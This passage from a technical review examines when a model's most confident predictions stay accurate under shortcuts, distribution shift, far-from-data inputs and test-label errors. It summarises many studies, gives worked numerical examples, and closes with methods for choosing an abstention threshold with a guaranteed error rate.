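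Another option is to keep the model and give each group its own confidence threshold, which requires knowing which group each input belongs to when the model is in use. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that a single threshold can produce very uneven coverage across 51 language versions of the same items. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each difficulty level of science questions to keep every level within an error limit. This reduced violations of the limit from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the model answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

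Separate thresholds can't help a group in which the model's more confident predictions are wrong more often. In the two-group example, the minority's accuracy is highest, at 30.9%, when the model answers every time, so the model could meet a stricter accuracy target only by abstaining on the whole group.

When the shortcut is visible in the input, a user can instead correct for its influence on the model's probabilities. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) does this for chest drains and pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training calibrates the model to how common the disease is among patients with drains and among patients without. Their method recalibrates the probabilities in each group as if the disease were equally common in both. For the three effusion patients in the earlier table, this would multiply the odds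 of effusion by 9, giving 0.5 to 1, 3 to 1 and 12 to 1. The model would then be wrong only about the patient whose effusion is barely visible, and its confidence in that prediction would drop from 95% to 67%.

Kina and Petersen measured how often the network gave a sick patient a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. This is the AUROC for disease, not for correctness. It was 0.995 when the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones didn't, but only 0.23 when the healthy patients had drains and the sick ones didn't. Recalibration raised the 0.23 to 0.73 but also lowered the 0.995 to 0.73. The network had therefore learned something about the lungs, but its reliance on drains had hidden this. The balanced test set had only 100 images.

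## Data that differ from the training data

The failures in the previous section can occur even when the test data match the training data. Other failures appear when the data change, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner or criminals write new malware. Any such difference between the training data and the data people later use the model on is called a distribution shift.

Researchers have known for years that shift damages confidence scores. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found in a large comparison that uncertainty estimates get worse as the shift gets stronger, and that a temperature fitted on clean data often stops working under even moderate shift. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang found that softmax confidence became unreliable when a question-answering model received questions from a new source. Neither result settles whether the most confident predictions still have the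 lowest error, because a score can get worse in three ways:

- A lower curve means that accuracy falls at every coverage, but confidence separates right from wrong predictions about as well as before.
- A weaker order means that AUROC falls towards 0.5, but more confident predictions are still right more often.
- A reversal means that more confident predictions are wrong more often than less confident ones, either across the whole ranking or in part of it, such as the top.

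If accuracy drops on the new data but more confident predictions are still more accurate, a user can often restore the old error rate by accepting fewer predictions. If confidence has become a weaker guide to which predictions are correct, the user must reject many more of them and may still not reach the old error rate. If the more confident predictions are now wrong more often, a stricter threshold raises the error rate.

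### How a changing mix reverses the order

The accuracy at a given confidence score is an average over all the kinds of input that receive that score, weighted by how common each kind is. A shift in the data changes these weights, so it can change how the scores rank by accuracy, even if the model gives each input the same prediction and score as before.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions on inputs similar to its training data. It makes 800 with high confidence, of which 98% are right, and 200 with medium confidence, of which 70% are right. On a new kind of input, it makes 95% of its predictions with high confidence and the rest with medium confidence, but only 10% are right at each level.

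| New inputs added | Accuracy at high confidence | Accuracy at medium confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 70% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 81% | 67% | 0.56 |
| 800 | 55% | 60% | 0.49 |

With 200 new inputs, the more confident predictions are still more accurate, but by a much smaller margin. The order reverses at about 570 new inputs, or 36% of the total, so with 800 the more confident predictions are less accurate. A test on familiar data would not reveal this, because it would show 98% and 70% in every case.

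More confident predictions still have lower error among the familiar inputs, and confidence is unrelated to error among the new ones, so the reversal comes entirely from mixing the two. In the shortcut groups in the previous section, by contrast, more confident predictions had higher error even within a group.

The result also depends on the model giving high confidence to a larger share of the new inputs (95%) than of the familiar ones (80%). If 80% of the 800 new inputs received high confidence, accuracy would be 59% at high confidence and 43% at medium. If only 20% did, accuracy would be 83% and 24%, and AUROC would be 0.80, almost as good as at the start. A model can therefore be very inaccurate on a new kind of input while its more confident predictions remain more accurate overall, as long as its confidence on the new inputs falls enough.

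### Corrupted satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy* by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026; a different paper from the retinal study of the same name) tested how far confidence falls when satellite images deteriorate. It covers 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on its output for clean images.

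They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images, each at five levels. The cloud was made of soft-edged random patterns and matching shadows, covering about 20% of the pixels at the mildest level and all of them at the strongest. The sensor noise reproduced the random errors that occur when a detector counts light and reads out the result. The motion blur averaged pixels along a horizontal line 3 to 21 pixels long.

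Average accuracy on four classification datasets fell from 84% on clean images to 15% under the heaviest cloud, 8% under the heaviest noise and 47% under the heaviest blur. Almost every encoder became overconfident. On average, 9.9% of test images had a wrong prediction, a confidence above 0.9 and an internal representation that had moved more than the median. The total share of confident errors is at least this high, because the figure excludes the half of the images whose representations moved least.

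Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when a model abstained on its least confident 10% of predictions. As the damage increased, the improvement shrank to zero. Abstaining even slightly lowered accuracy for the untrained baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under noise. They conclude that abstention can't avoid errors made with high confidence.

Low accuracy itself explains part of this decline, however. If a model is right on 15% of images, abstaining on a tenth of them can raise its accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if its confidence orders the images perfectly. The rescaled excess AURC, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one, is a better measure of the order.

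| Test images | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Rescaled excess | Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.26 | 9.3 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.51 | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.71 | 1.7 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracy and excess AURC. Because accuracy varies between encoders and datasets, the true rescaled values are probably somewhat higher. Even so, the calculated values suggest that heavy cloud lowers the curve and seriously weakens the ranking by confidence, but usually doesn't destroy it. Where the gain is negative, the least confident tenth of predictions was right more often than the rest, but these negative gains are very small.

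More confident predictions also tended to have lower error on corrupted everyday images. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.815 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

### Representations that move too little

On clean images, the satellite encoders were at least as accurate and as well calibrated as the encoders trained on everyday photographs. But they became more overconfident at every level of every kind of image corruption. They made confident errors of the kind described above on 14% of their test images, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders.

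Lehmann and colleagues looked for a cause in the encoders' internal representations. They measured similarity using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to each other after corruption. It averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. The satellite encoders' confidence was also almost unrelated to how far corruption moved an image's representation (the correlation was −0.07, compared with −0.17 for the others).

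These measurements suggest that training on satellite images teaches an encoder to ignore small disturbances. The representation then barely changes when a cloud hides the scene, so the classifier stays about as confident even though the information it needs is missing. In all 15 combinations of damage type and level, encoders whose representations changed less tended to have a larger increase in calibration error, with a median rank correlation of 0.39.

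The evidence is only correlational. The same encoders appear in all 15 combinations, and the two groups also differ in size, architecture and training recipe. Training on everyday photographs often includes blurred and recoloured pictures, which could explain part of those networks' advantage. Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to handle any sensor, is a clear exception. Its representations changed little (0.79), but it had the fewest confident errors of all, at 3%.

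### New kinds of familiar things

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that, unlike corruption, leaves the image clear. In their example, a model learns to tell vehicles from animals using only aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats, and then has to classify a ship and a deer. The correct answers are still "vehicle" and "animal", but neither subtype was in the training data.

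They trained five network designs from scratch on such tasks. The largest task, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 others held back for testing. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on unseen subtypes, but average confidence fell by only 7 to 16. On iNaturalist, where the networks had to name the biological order of an unfamiliar species, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

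The results in the table are for ResNet-50, except those on CIFAR-100, which are for the smaller ResNet-18. Each cell gives the figure for familiar subtypes first and unseen subtypes second.

| Task | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85% to 45% | 91% to 79% | 0.89 to 0.73 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91% to 61% | 93% to 82% | 0.93 to 0.78 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89% to 57% | 93% to 84% | 0.93 to 0.75 |
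| BREEDS, objects | 84% to 45% | 88% to 72% | 0.92 to 0.76 |
| iNaturalist | 76% to 64% | 87% to 83% | 0.90 to 0.85 |

In this study, AUROC fell in every case but stayed well above 0.5, so confidence still tended to rank correct predictions above wrong ones, though less reliably. On ImageNet-25, AURC rose 18-fold, from 0.011 to 0.196, and more than half of that rise came from lower accuracy. AURC would still have been about 0.11 if confidence had ranked the unseen subtypes as well as the familiar ones by the rescaled measure.

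Mixing familiar and unseen subtypes probably wouldn't reverse the order either. On ImageNet-25, 80% of predictions for familiar subtypes had a confidence above about 0.93, compared with 50% for unseen subtypes. Unlike the new inputs in the worked example, the unseen subtypes reached very high confidence less often.

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence would fall by the same amount for any equal loss of accuracy. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the familiar images and adjusted the strength until accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. Confidence thus responds more to degraded images than to clear images of something new. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet helped only partly, because confidence fell by 14.5 points on ImageNet-25's unseen subtypes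 instead of 11.2, while accuracy fell by almost as much as before.

These averages combine categories with very different accuracy. The model was trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy on new kinds was 96%. It was trained on three kinds of big cat, and on new kinds its accuracy was 5% and its average confidence about 86%. The big cat results are close to those for the new inputs in the worked example, where 10% of the predictions were right and most had high confidence.

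Across the 25 categories, the fewer subtypes the model had seen, the more overconfident it was on unseen ones (a rank correlation of −0.82). An experiment by Su and colleagues supports a causal link. When they raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed, the gap in calibration error between familiar and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23.

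A model's confidence also may not drop when an input lacks the necessary evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini received a third as many frames from each video, and its confidence changed only slightly. Stricter confidence thresholds still gave lower error rates, but the accuracy at a given confidence score may have changed.

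### From company filings to tweets

Text classifiers have the same problem when the style or subject changes. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to find the names of people, organisations and places. They tested the models on other filings, financial news and tweets on general topics, using about 300 sentences from each.

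One model was BERT, an encoder that labels each word in a sentence. The other was the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small generative model that writes out a formatted list of names. The table shows how well several scores separated correct names from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model and confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, softmax probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
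| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, probability of the name's own tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement among five outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

BERT had the best score on filings but the worst on news and tweets, so testing confidence scores only on filings would have led to a poor choice for the other two sources. The whole-output probability also became much less useful, probably because of the formatting tokens discussed in the section on language models. On tweets, it averaged above 0.9 even for wrong names.

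Zheng and colleagues then measured abstention on whole sentences, counting a sentence as wrong if it contains any error. They ranked Qwen's sentences by the probability of the least certain name in each. On filings, the error rate fell from 34.3% for all sentences to below 2% for the most confident 40%. On news, it fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage, so abstention was still useful, although the ranking separated correct sentences from wrong ones less well. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores could be used to select a usefully large set of correct ones. AURC was between 0.92 and 0.95, compared with about 0.95 for a random ranking and about 0.80 for a perfect one.

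On tweets, ranking sentences by confidence was close to random, but ranking individual names still worked, though less well than on filings. Keeping only the most confident 60% of the names Qwen found raised the share that were correct from 31% to 43%, a slightly larger improvement than on news. Tweets in this test contain about two names each, against one in the other sources, so a model has more chances to get a sentence wrong.

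Zheng and colleagues also grouped Qwen's names by how many of the five outputs included them. Accuracy rose with agreement at the low and middle levels, but on news and tweets it dropped in the group with the highest agreement. They inspected the outputs and found that the model repeatedly picked out prominent capitalised words as people or organisations, so a wrong name could appear in all five. The AUROC of 0.67 to 0.68 does not show the drop in accuracy at the highest agreement.

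Both models are very small by current standards. A single training run of a version of Qwen with three times as many parameters gave similar results, but this is weak evidence of how the largest models would behave.

### One threshold, five error rates

Even when more confident predictions still have lower error on new kinds of data, a confidence threshold chosen on data similar to the training data may let through far more errors than expected. In *TrustAgent-RFF*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify radio transmitters from tiny hardware imperfections in their signals, then changed the conditions. The table compares the error rate for all predictions with the rate for those with a confidence of at least 0.9, across six network designs.

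| Dataset | What changed | Error rate, all predictions | Error rate, confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSTAR | Day | 47–62% | 3.0% |
| Bluetooth | Location | 29–57% | 13.7% |
| WiSig | Day | 49–67% | 45.4% |
| LoRa | Day | 68–96% | 51.9% |
| ORACLE | Distance | 75–91% | 83.9% |

The comparison is loose because the last column isn't specific to one network design. Still, the confident predictions on NetSTAR and Bluetooth were clearly more accurate than the rest, and those on LoRa probably were. On ORACLE, the confident predictions were apparently no more accurate than average, and five out of six were wrong. These networks had identified 84% to 93% of ORACLE's transmitters correctly at the distances in their training data.

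NetSTAR shows that models with low accuracy can still have a low error rate on their most confident predictions. Its networks were wrong about half the time overall, but only 3.0% of the time on their confident predictions. Their accuracy was already mediocre before the change and fell by only about 5 points on average, so this shift was much milder than ORACLE's.

### Malware that changes over time

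The data used in malware detection shift continually, because malware developers keep changing their software to evade detectors and harmless apps change as well. Herzog and colleagues tracked Android malware detectors over 30 months, ending in December 2024. They trained the detectors on about 68,000 apps from 2021, then gave them correct labels for 400 new apps each month. They compared 16 combinations of detector and confidence score.

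Every detector's F1 fell by between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month over the period. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AUROC also fell for 13 of the 16 combinations. The table shows six of them.

| Detector and confidence score | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|
| DRMD, softmax probability | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, softmax probability | 0.72 | 0.65 |
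| HCC, softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, softmax probability | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| CADE, distance from typical training apps | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Higher confidence is less strongly associated with lower error for DRMD and DeepDrebin. The two HCC rows have identical predictions but different confidence scores, so they show that the choice of score can determine whether confidence tracks error. HCC's softmax probability ranked errors as well at the end as at the start. The score based on similar training apps fell slightly below chance, meaning that, over the whole ranking, wrong predictions tended to receive slightly higher confidence than correct ones.

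Reversals are larger among the most confident predictions. A typical detector was wrong on about 8.1% of all predictions. DRMD was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1%, but only 5.5% of its most confident 10%. With CADE's distance score, 16.8% of the most confident 1% were wrong, and the error rate stayed above 8.1% until about 35% of predictions were included. CADE's score is based on the assumption that errors lie far from the typical examples of each class. In this test, many errors lay close to them, as one would expect if new malware resembles harmless apps.

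One exception was DeepDrebin, whose error rate was 3.9% for its most confident quarter of predictions and 4.6% for its most confident half. The results don't show that change over time alone caused the reversals among the most confident predictions, because those figures are averages over the whole 30 months. The decline in AUROC is better evidence about the effect of time.

On AndroZoo, an older collection of apps, the detector improved while its confidence scores became worse at separating correct predictions from errors. With 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to be more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions, which anyone monitoring only F1 would have missed.

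In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes missing data, such as a film with few ratings, from missing context, such as tastes that have changed since training. Doku used the number of past ratings as a simple confidence score and found that abstaining when it was low worked well if the problem was missing data. When the test ratings came from a later period, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three steps, as many as when predictions were ranked at random. Many old ratings can make a prediction look well supported even if people's tastes have since changed. With scores based on disagreement within an ensemble, or on how recent the ratings were, accuracy fell at only one or two steps.

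### Inputs far from all the training data

High confidence on very unfamiliar inputs has a mathematical explanation in ReLU networks, a common type of network. Their units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the logits are straight-line functions of the input, joined at bends. Bends are useful only where there are training data to fit, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost pieces extend forever because no data lie farther out for another bend to fit.

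Suppose one moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. After some distance, the input stays within a single outer piece, where the difference between two logits has the form

difference = slope × distance + constant

Unless the slope is zero, the difference grows without limit. With two classes, a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0, confidence is 88% at a distance of 4, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The training data influenced these values only by fixing the last slope.

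*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction, with any number of classes. The only condition is that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the same linear piece of the network, which is true of practically any trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. If the logits are divided by 10, the input reaches the same confidence at about ten times the distance.

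This is the dangerous case in the worked example. The new inputs receive higher confidence than most familiar ones, so they rank near the top, but there is no reason to expect their predictions to be right. Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analyse, behave differently. Their outputs are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all these functions are close to zero, so all classes have nearly equal probability and confidence is close to its minimum.

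*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a ReLU network similar behaviour by adding an extra class whose probability is designed to dominate those of the real classes far from the training data.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Networks can still be very confident about unfamiliar images. In one example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a network mistook a rotated 8 for a 6 with 99.95% confidence.

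A more common cause may be that a network represents an unfamiliar input in almost the same way as a familiar one. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, who concluded that this overlap contributes more to bad uncertainty estimates than confident extrapolation does. The satellite encoders fit that explanation, since their representations barely changed under cloud. The unseen subtypes on ImageNet-25 fit it too, since on average they were slightly closer to the training categories in ResNet-50's internal representation than new images of familiar subtypes were.

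## Checks and repairs before relying on the most confident predictions

Someone who wants to act only on a model's most confident predictions needs to know how often those predictions are wrong. The usual test results are rarely enough to estimate this, because they contain few high-confidence errors and some of those come from wrong test labels.

### How many predictions it takes

If a share b of the accepted predictions is wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent predictions is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for b gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate, with 95% confidence. After 100 predictions without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 predictions if none are wrong, and more if some are.

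| Errors seen | Upper bound on the error rate | Predictions needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Only predictions above the threshold count, so a user who plans to act on the most confident 1% would have to run the model on 300,000 inputs to get 3,000 such predictions, but would need labels only for those 3,000.

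The predictions also have to be independent of each other and of the training data. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) trained a model to recognise 120 plant diseases and other conditions from photographs. They found 3,233 pairs of duplicate or nearly identical images split between the training, validation and test folders of their original collection. A model can classify a test image correctly by remembering its copy from the training data, so they removed the duplicates and divided the images again.

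The phone version of their model made 252 errors on the new test set of 16,363 images. Of these errors, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, 18 were above 0.99 and none was above 0.999. The upper bound on the error rate for predictions above 0.999 depends on how many images scored that high. It is 0.1% if 3,000 did, but 1% if only 300 did.

Ahmed and Abbas also report accuracy at four thresholds, which they had chosen on separate images. Readers can calculate the number of errors in each slice of the ranking from those figures.

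| Slice of the ranking | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 80% | 13,045 | 42 | 0.3% |
| Next 10% | 1,665 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Next 5% | 805 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Next 3% | 504 | 44 | 8.7% |
| Least confident 2% | 344 | 157 | 46% |

The least confident 5% of predictions contain 201 of the 252 errors, but confidence is of little help in finding errors among the rest. Reducing coverage from 95% to 80% would reject another 2,470 images to avoid nine errors, and the error rate would stay at about 0.3%.

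### Wrong labels that look like confident errors

If 1% of test labels are wrong, a model that is always right will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, often with high confidence. The measured error rate then can't be as low as 0.1% at any confidence threshold, unless the wrong labels happen to be on less confident predictions.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. They flagged examples where a model gave another class a much higher probability than the recorded one, a pattern that also appears when the model makes a confident error. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example. The label was wrong for 15 of the 100 flagged images of handwritten digits in MNIST, 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, 2,916 of 5,440 in ImageNet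 and 82 of 93 newsgroup posts. Wrong labels can therefore account for most of the apparent confident errors in one dataset but only a minority in another.

The most direct recheck of confident errors used hospital records. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict whether a patient's record would contain a diagnosis code for diabetes. Three physicians then reviewed 64 cases in which the network confidently contradicted the record, with a predicted probability above 0.83 or below 0.17. Without knowing the prediction or the recorded diagnosis, the physicians agreed with the network in 52 cases. They were confident in 39 of the 64 cases, and agreed with the network in 37 of those.

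Most of these apparent errors were probably mistakes in the records. But the physicians saw only the information the network had, which didn't include clinical notes. If the deciding fact was in a note, the physicians and the network could have made the same mistake.

Reviews of all of a model's apparent errors, not only the confident ones, have also found many wrong labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of a large ImageNet model. They judged that 298 were correct, unclear or the result of a bad label, and that about 40% of the other 378 were mistakes a person would find obvious. The reviewers could see the model's prediction and its confidence, which may have made them more lenient.

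The share of bad labels can also differ greatly between classes. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* covers screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Among images where the model and the label disagreed, experts overturned 63.6% of the positive labels but only 5.2% of the negative ones.

Checking labels only where the model disagrees with them makes the model look better than it is, because a wrong prediction can also match a wrong label and be counted as correct. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object appears in a picture. On one of the benchmark's three subsets, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models after the correction.

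Wrong labels may hide more model errors in RVL-CDIP, the standard collection for classifying scanned documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels and found about 10.5% wrong, yet the best published model disagrees with the test labels only 1.2% of the time. If the test labels are about as bad as the rest, the model must be reproducing the wrong label on roughly 9% of test documents. These errors count as correct predictions, so the most confident predictions could include many of them and still have a low measured error rate.

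A fair recheck therefore includes some predictions that appear to be correct, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues did this in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (2026), for a model that looks for the parasite behind Chagas disease. They mixed 40 apparently correct predictions with the 44 apparent errors. The reviewers decided that the label was wrong for 6 of the 11 false positives and 3 of the 33 false negatives. However, the reviewers counted any recognisable part of a parasite, while the original labels required its marked centre to be inside the image. Some of the six "wrong" labels may reflect only this difference.

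### Testing the threshold where it will be used

Even with perfect labels, a result from one set of inputs may not apply to another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question instead of generating text. The table shows Jev's error rate when its top option had a probability of at least 0.9.

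| Question set | Answers at 0.9 or above | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 848 | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| WMDP-Cyber (computer security) | 550 | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| LitQA2 (biology literature) | 21 | 38.1% | 21–59% |

The LitQA2 figure is based on only eight errors in 21 answers, so the true rate is very uncertain. But even the low end of its interval is about five times the rate on WMDP-Bio. On another set, SeqQA, Jev made no errors at this level, with an upper limit of 5% on the error rate.

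More confident answers were still more accurate within the larger sets. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares dropped the least confident 40% of answers, accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points on WMDP-Bio, to 97.1%, and by 15.5 points on WMDP-Cyber, to 78.9%.

Users also need to find out what the reported number is. Jev returns a separate field called "confidence", which Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares worked out to be a rescaled probability. If the top option has probability p and there are n options,

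confidence = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options, a confidence of 0.9 means a probability of 0.925. The rescaling can also change the order when questions have different numbers of options. A probability of 0.90 with two options becomes 0.80, while a probability of 0.85 with ten options becomes 0.83 and ranks higher. The rescaling made almost no difference to AUROC in their data, but it would matter to anyone who read the confidence field as the chance of being right.

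### Searching for confident errors

The most confident predictions can have an acceptable average error even if one group has many confident errors. If the groups are known, the basic check is to plot a separate risk-coverage curve for each, with enough data to make it meaningful. Fifteen of the 120 classes in the plant test set have fewer than 20 images, and even 20 correct predictions in a row are compatible with an error rate of 14%.

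When nobody knows which groups to check, a useful first step is to look for shortcuts by training a simple model on features that shouldn't determine the answer. Ahmed and Abbas predicted the plant label from only the borders and framing of each photograph, and were right 23.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance. Larson and Leach did the same with the identification codes stamped on scanned documents. A model given only the codes was 69% accurate on 16 categories, and removing the codes lowered the accuracy of one of the best models by 11 percentage points. Each shortcut suggests a group to check, such as documents whose code points to the wrong category.

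Other methods search for weak groups automatically. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed sorting a model's confident predictions into clusters of similar inputs and asking people to label a few from each. Their algorithm then selects more inputs for labeling from the clusters where errors turn up, while still sampling the others occasionally. This finds errors efficiently if they are clustered, but they aren't always. Vasudevan and colleagues found that most of the pairs of classes their ImageNet model confused were confused only once or twice.

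Any weak group found by searching has to be tested again on new data. If a model has a 2% error rate everywhere and someone checks 100 groups of 50 predictions, there is an 83% chance that at least one group will have four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 8%. Ahmed and Abbas found that recall for fruit images was 7 points lower in the phone version of their model than in the full-size one, but they call the result exploratory because they chose the group after looking at the errors.

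People can also look for confident errors that the test set doesn't contain. Researchers call these "unknown unknowns", because neither the model's confidence nor the test results reveal them. In the *Beat the Machine* project, which began in 2011, Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, with larger rewards when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The workers found many more high-confidence errors than conventional checks did, and these errors often formed coherent groups that the model had missed entirely.

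Random samples can be used to estimate an error rate, but paid searches cannot, because the workers choose which cases to submit. However, if the error rate is 0.5%, random sampling requires labelling about 200 predictions for each error found.

### Repairs that change the order

If the most confident predictions contain too many real errors, the user needs a score that ranks those errors lower. Ensembles, normalised logits and training for the worst group, all described in earlier sections, can change the ranking. Two other options replace the score without changing the predictions.

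One option is to train a separate model to predict whether each prediction is right. It needs labelled examples that the original model didn't train on, and it can use the original model's internal representation as well as its probabilities. The main difficulty is that confident errors are rare. The plant model made only 42 errors among its most confident 80% of test images, which is too few to learn much from, and some of those may be mistakes in the labels. An error predictor trained on all 252 errors would mostly learn to recognise cases that already have low confidence.

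The training objective also matters when a model chooses which predictions to keep. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained such a model for good calibration rather than high accuracy. They point out that it might reject predictions with a stated confidence of 0.7 that are right 99% of the time, and keep others at 0.7 that are right 70% of the time. This improves calibration but makes the accepted predictions less accurate. An error predictor also offers no guarantee of its own, because if the data change, it will still flag the kinds of errors found in the old data.

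A second option is to check whether the network changed its answer late in training. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) save copies of the network (checkpoints) during training and run each new input through all of them. An input gets a low score if checkpoints disagree with the final prediction, and disagreement late in training counts most. This method uses only the predicted classes, whereas the snapshot method of Geifman and colleagues averages the checkpoints' confidence.

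The table shows the coverage each score allowed at an error rate of about 0.5%.

| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Checkpoint disagreement | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.0% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 68.4% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

At an error rate of 2%, the gain over softmax was much smaller on the house numbers, where coverage rose only from 97.6% to 98.5%, and on the cats and dogs. It was slightly larger on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training did equally well but requires training the network differently. Checkpoint disagreement works on any existing model whose developers saved the checkpoints, but customers who can reach a model only through the developer's website or software interface usually can't use this method.

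Rabanser and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the method. It relies on wrong predictions changing during training, but errors caused by a shortcut may stay the same. If the network learned the shortcut early and kept using it, every checkpoint would give the same wrong answer.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Once the order is settled, the user still has to choose a threshold. Picking the one that just meets the target on test data is too optimistic, because it may have met the target by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this with a procedure that takes a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing it:

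1. Rank m labelled cases by confidence. They must be independent draws from the same source as the future inputs, and the model must not have trained on them.
2. Try the confidence of the middle case as the threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Find the error rate at which so few errors would occur only with probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This is the upper bound for that threshold.
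4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one. Repeat until there have been k attempts, halving the range each time.
5. Return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k allows for the k chances to get lucky, but it also raises the number of cases needed. With δ = 5% and several thousand labelled cases, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 0.1% takes about 5,600 error-free predictions above the threshold, instead of 3,000.

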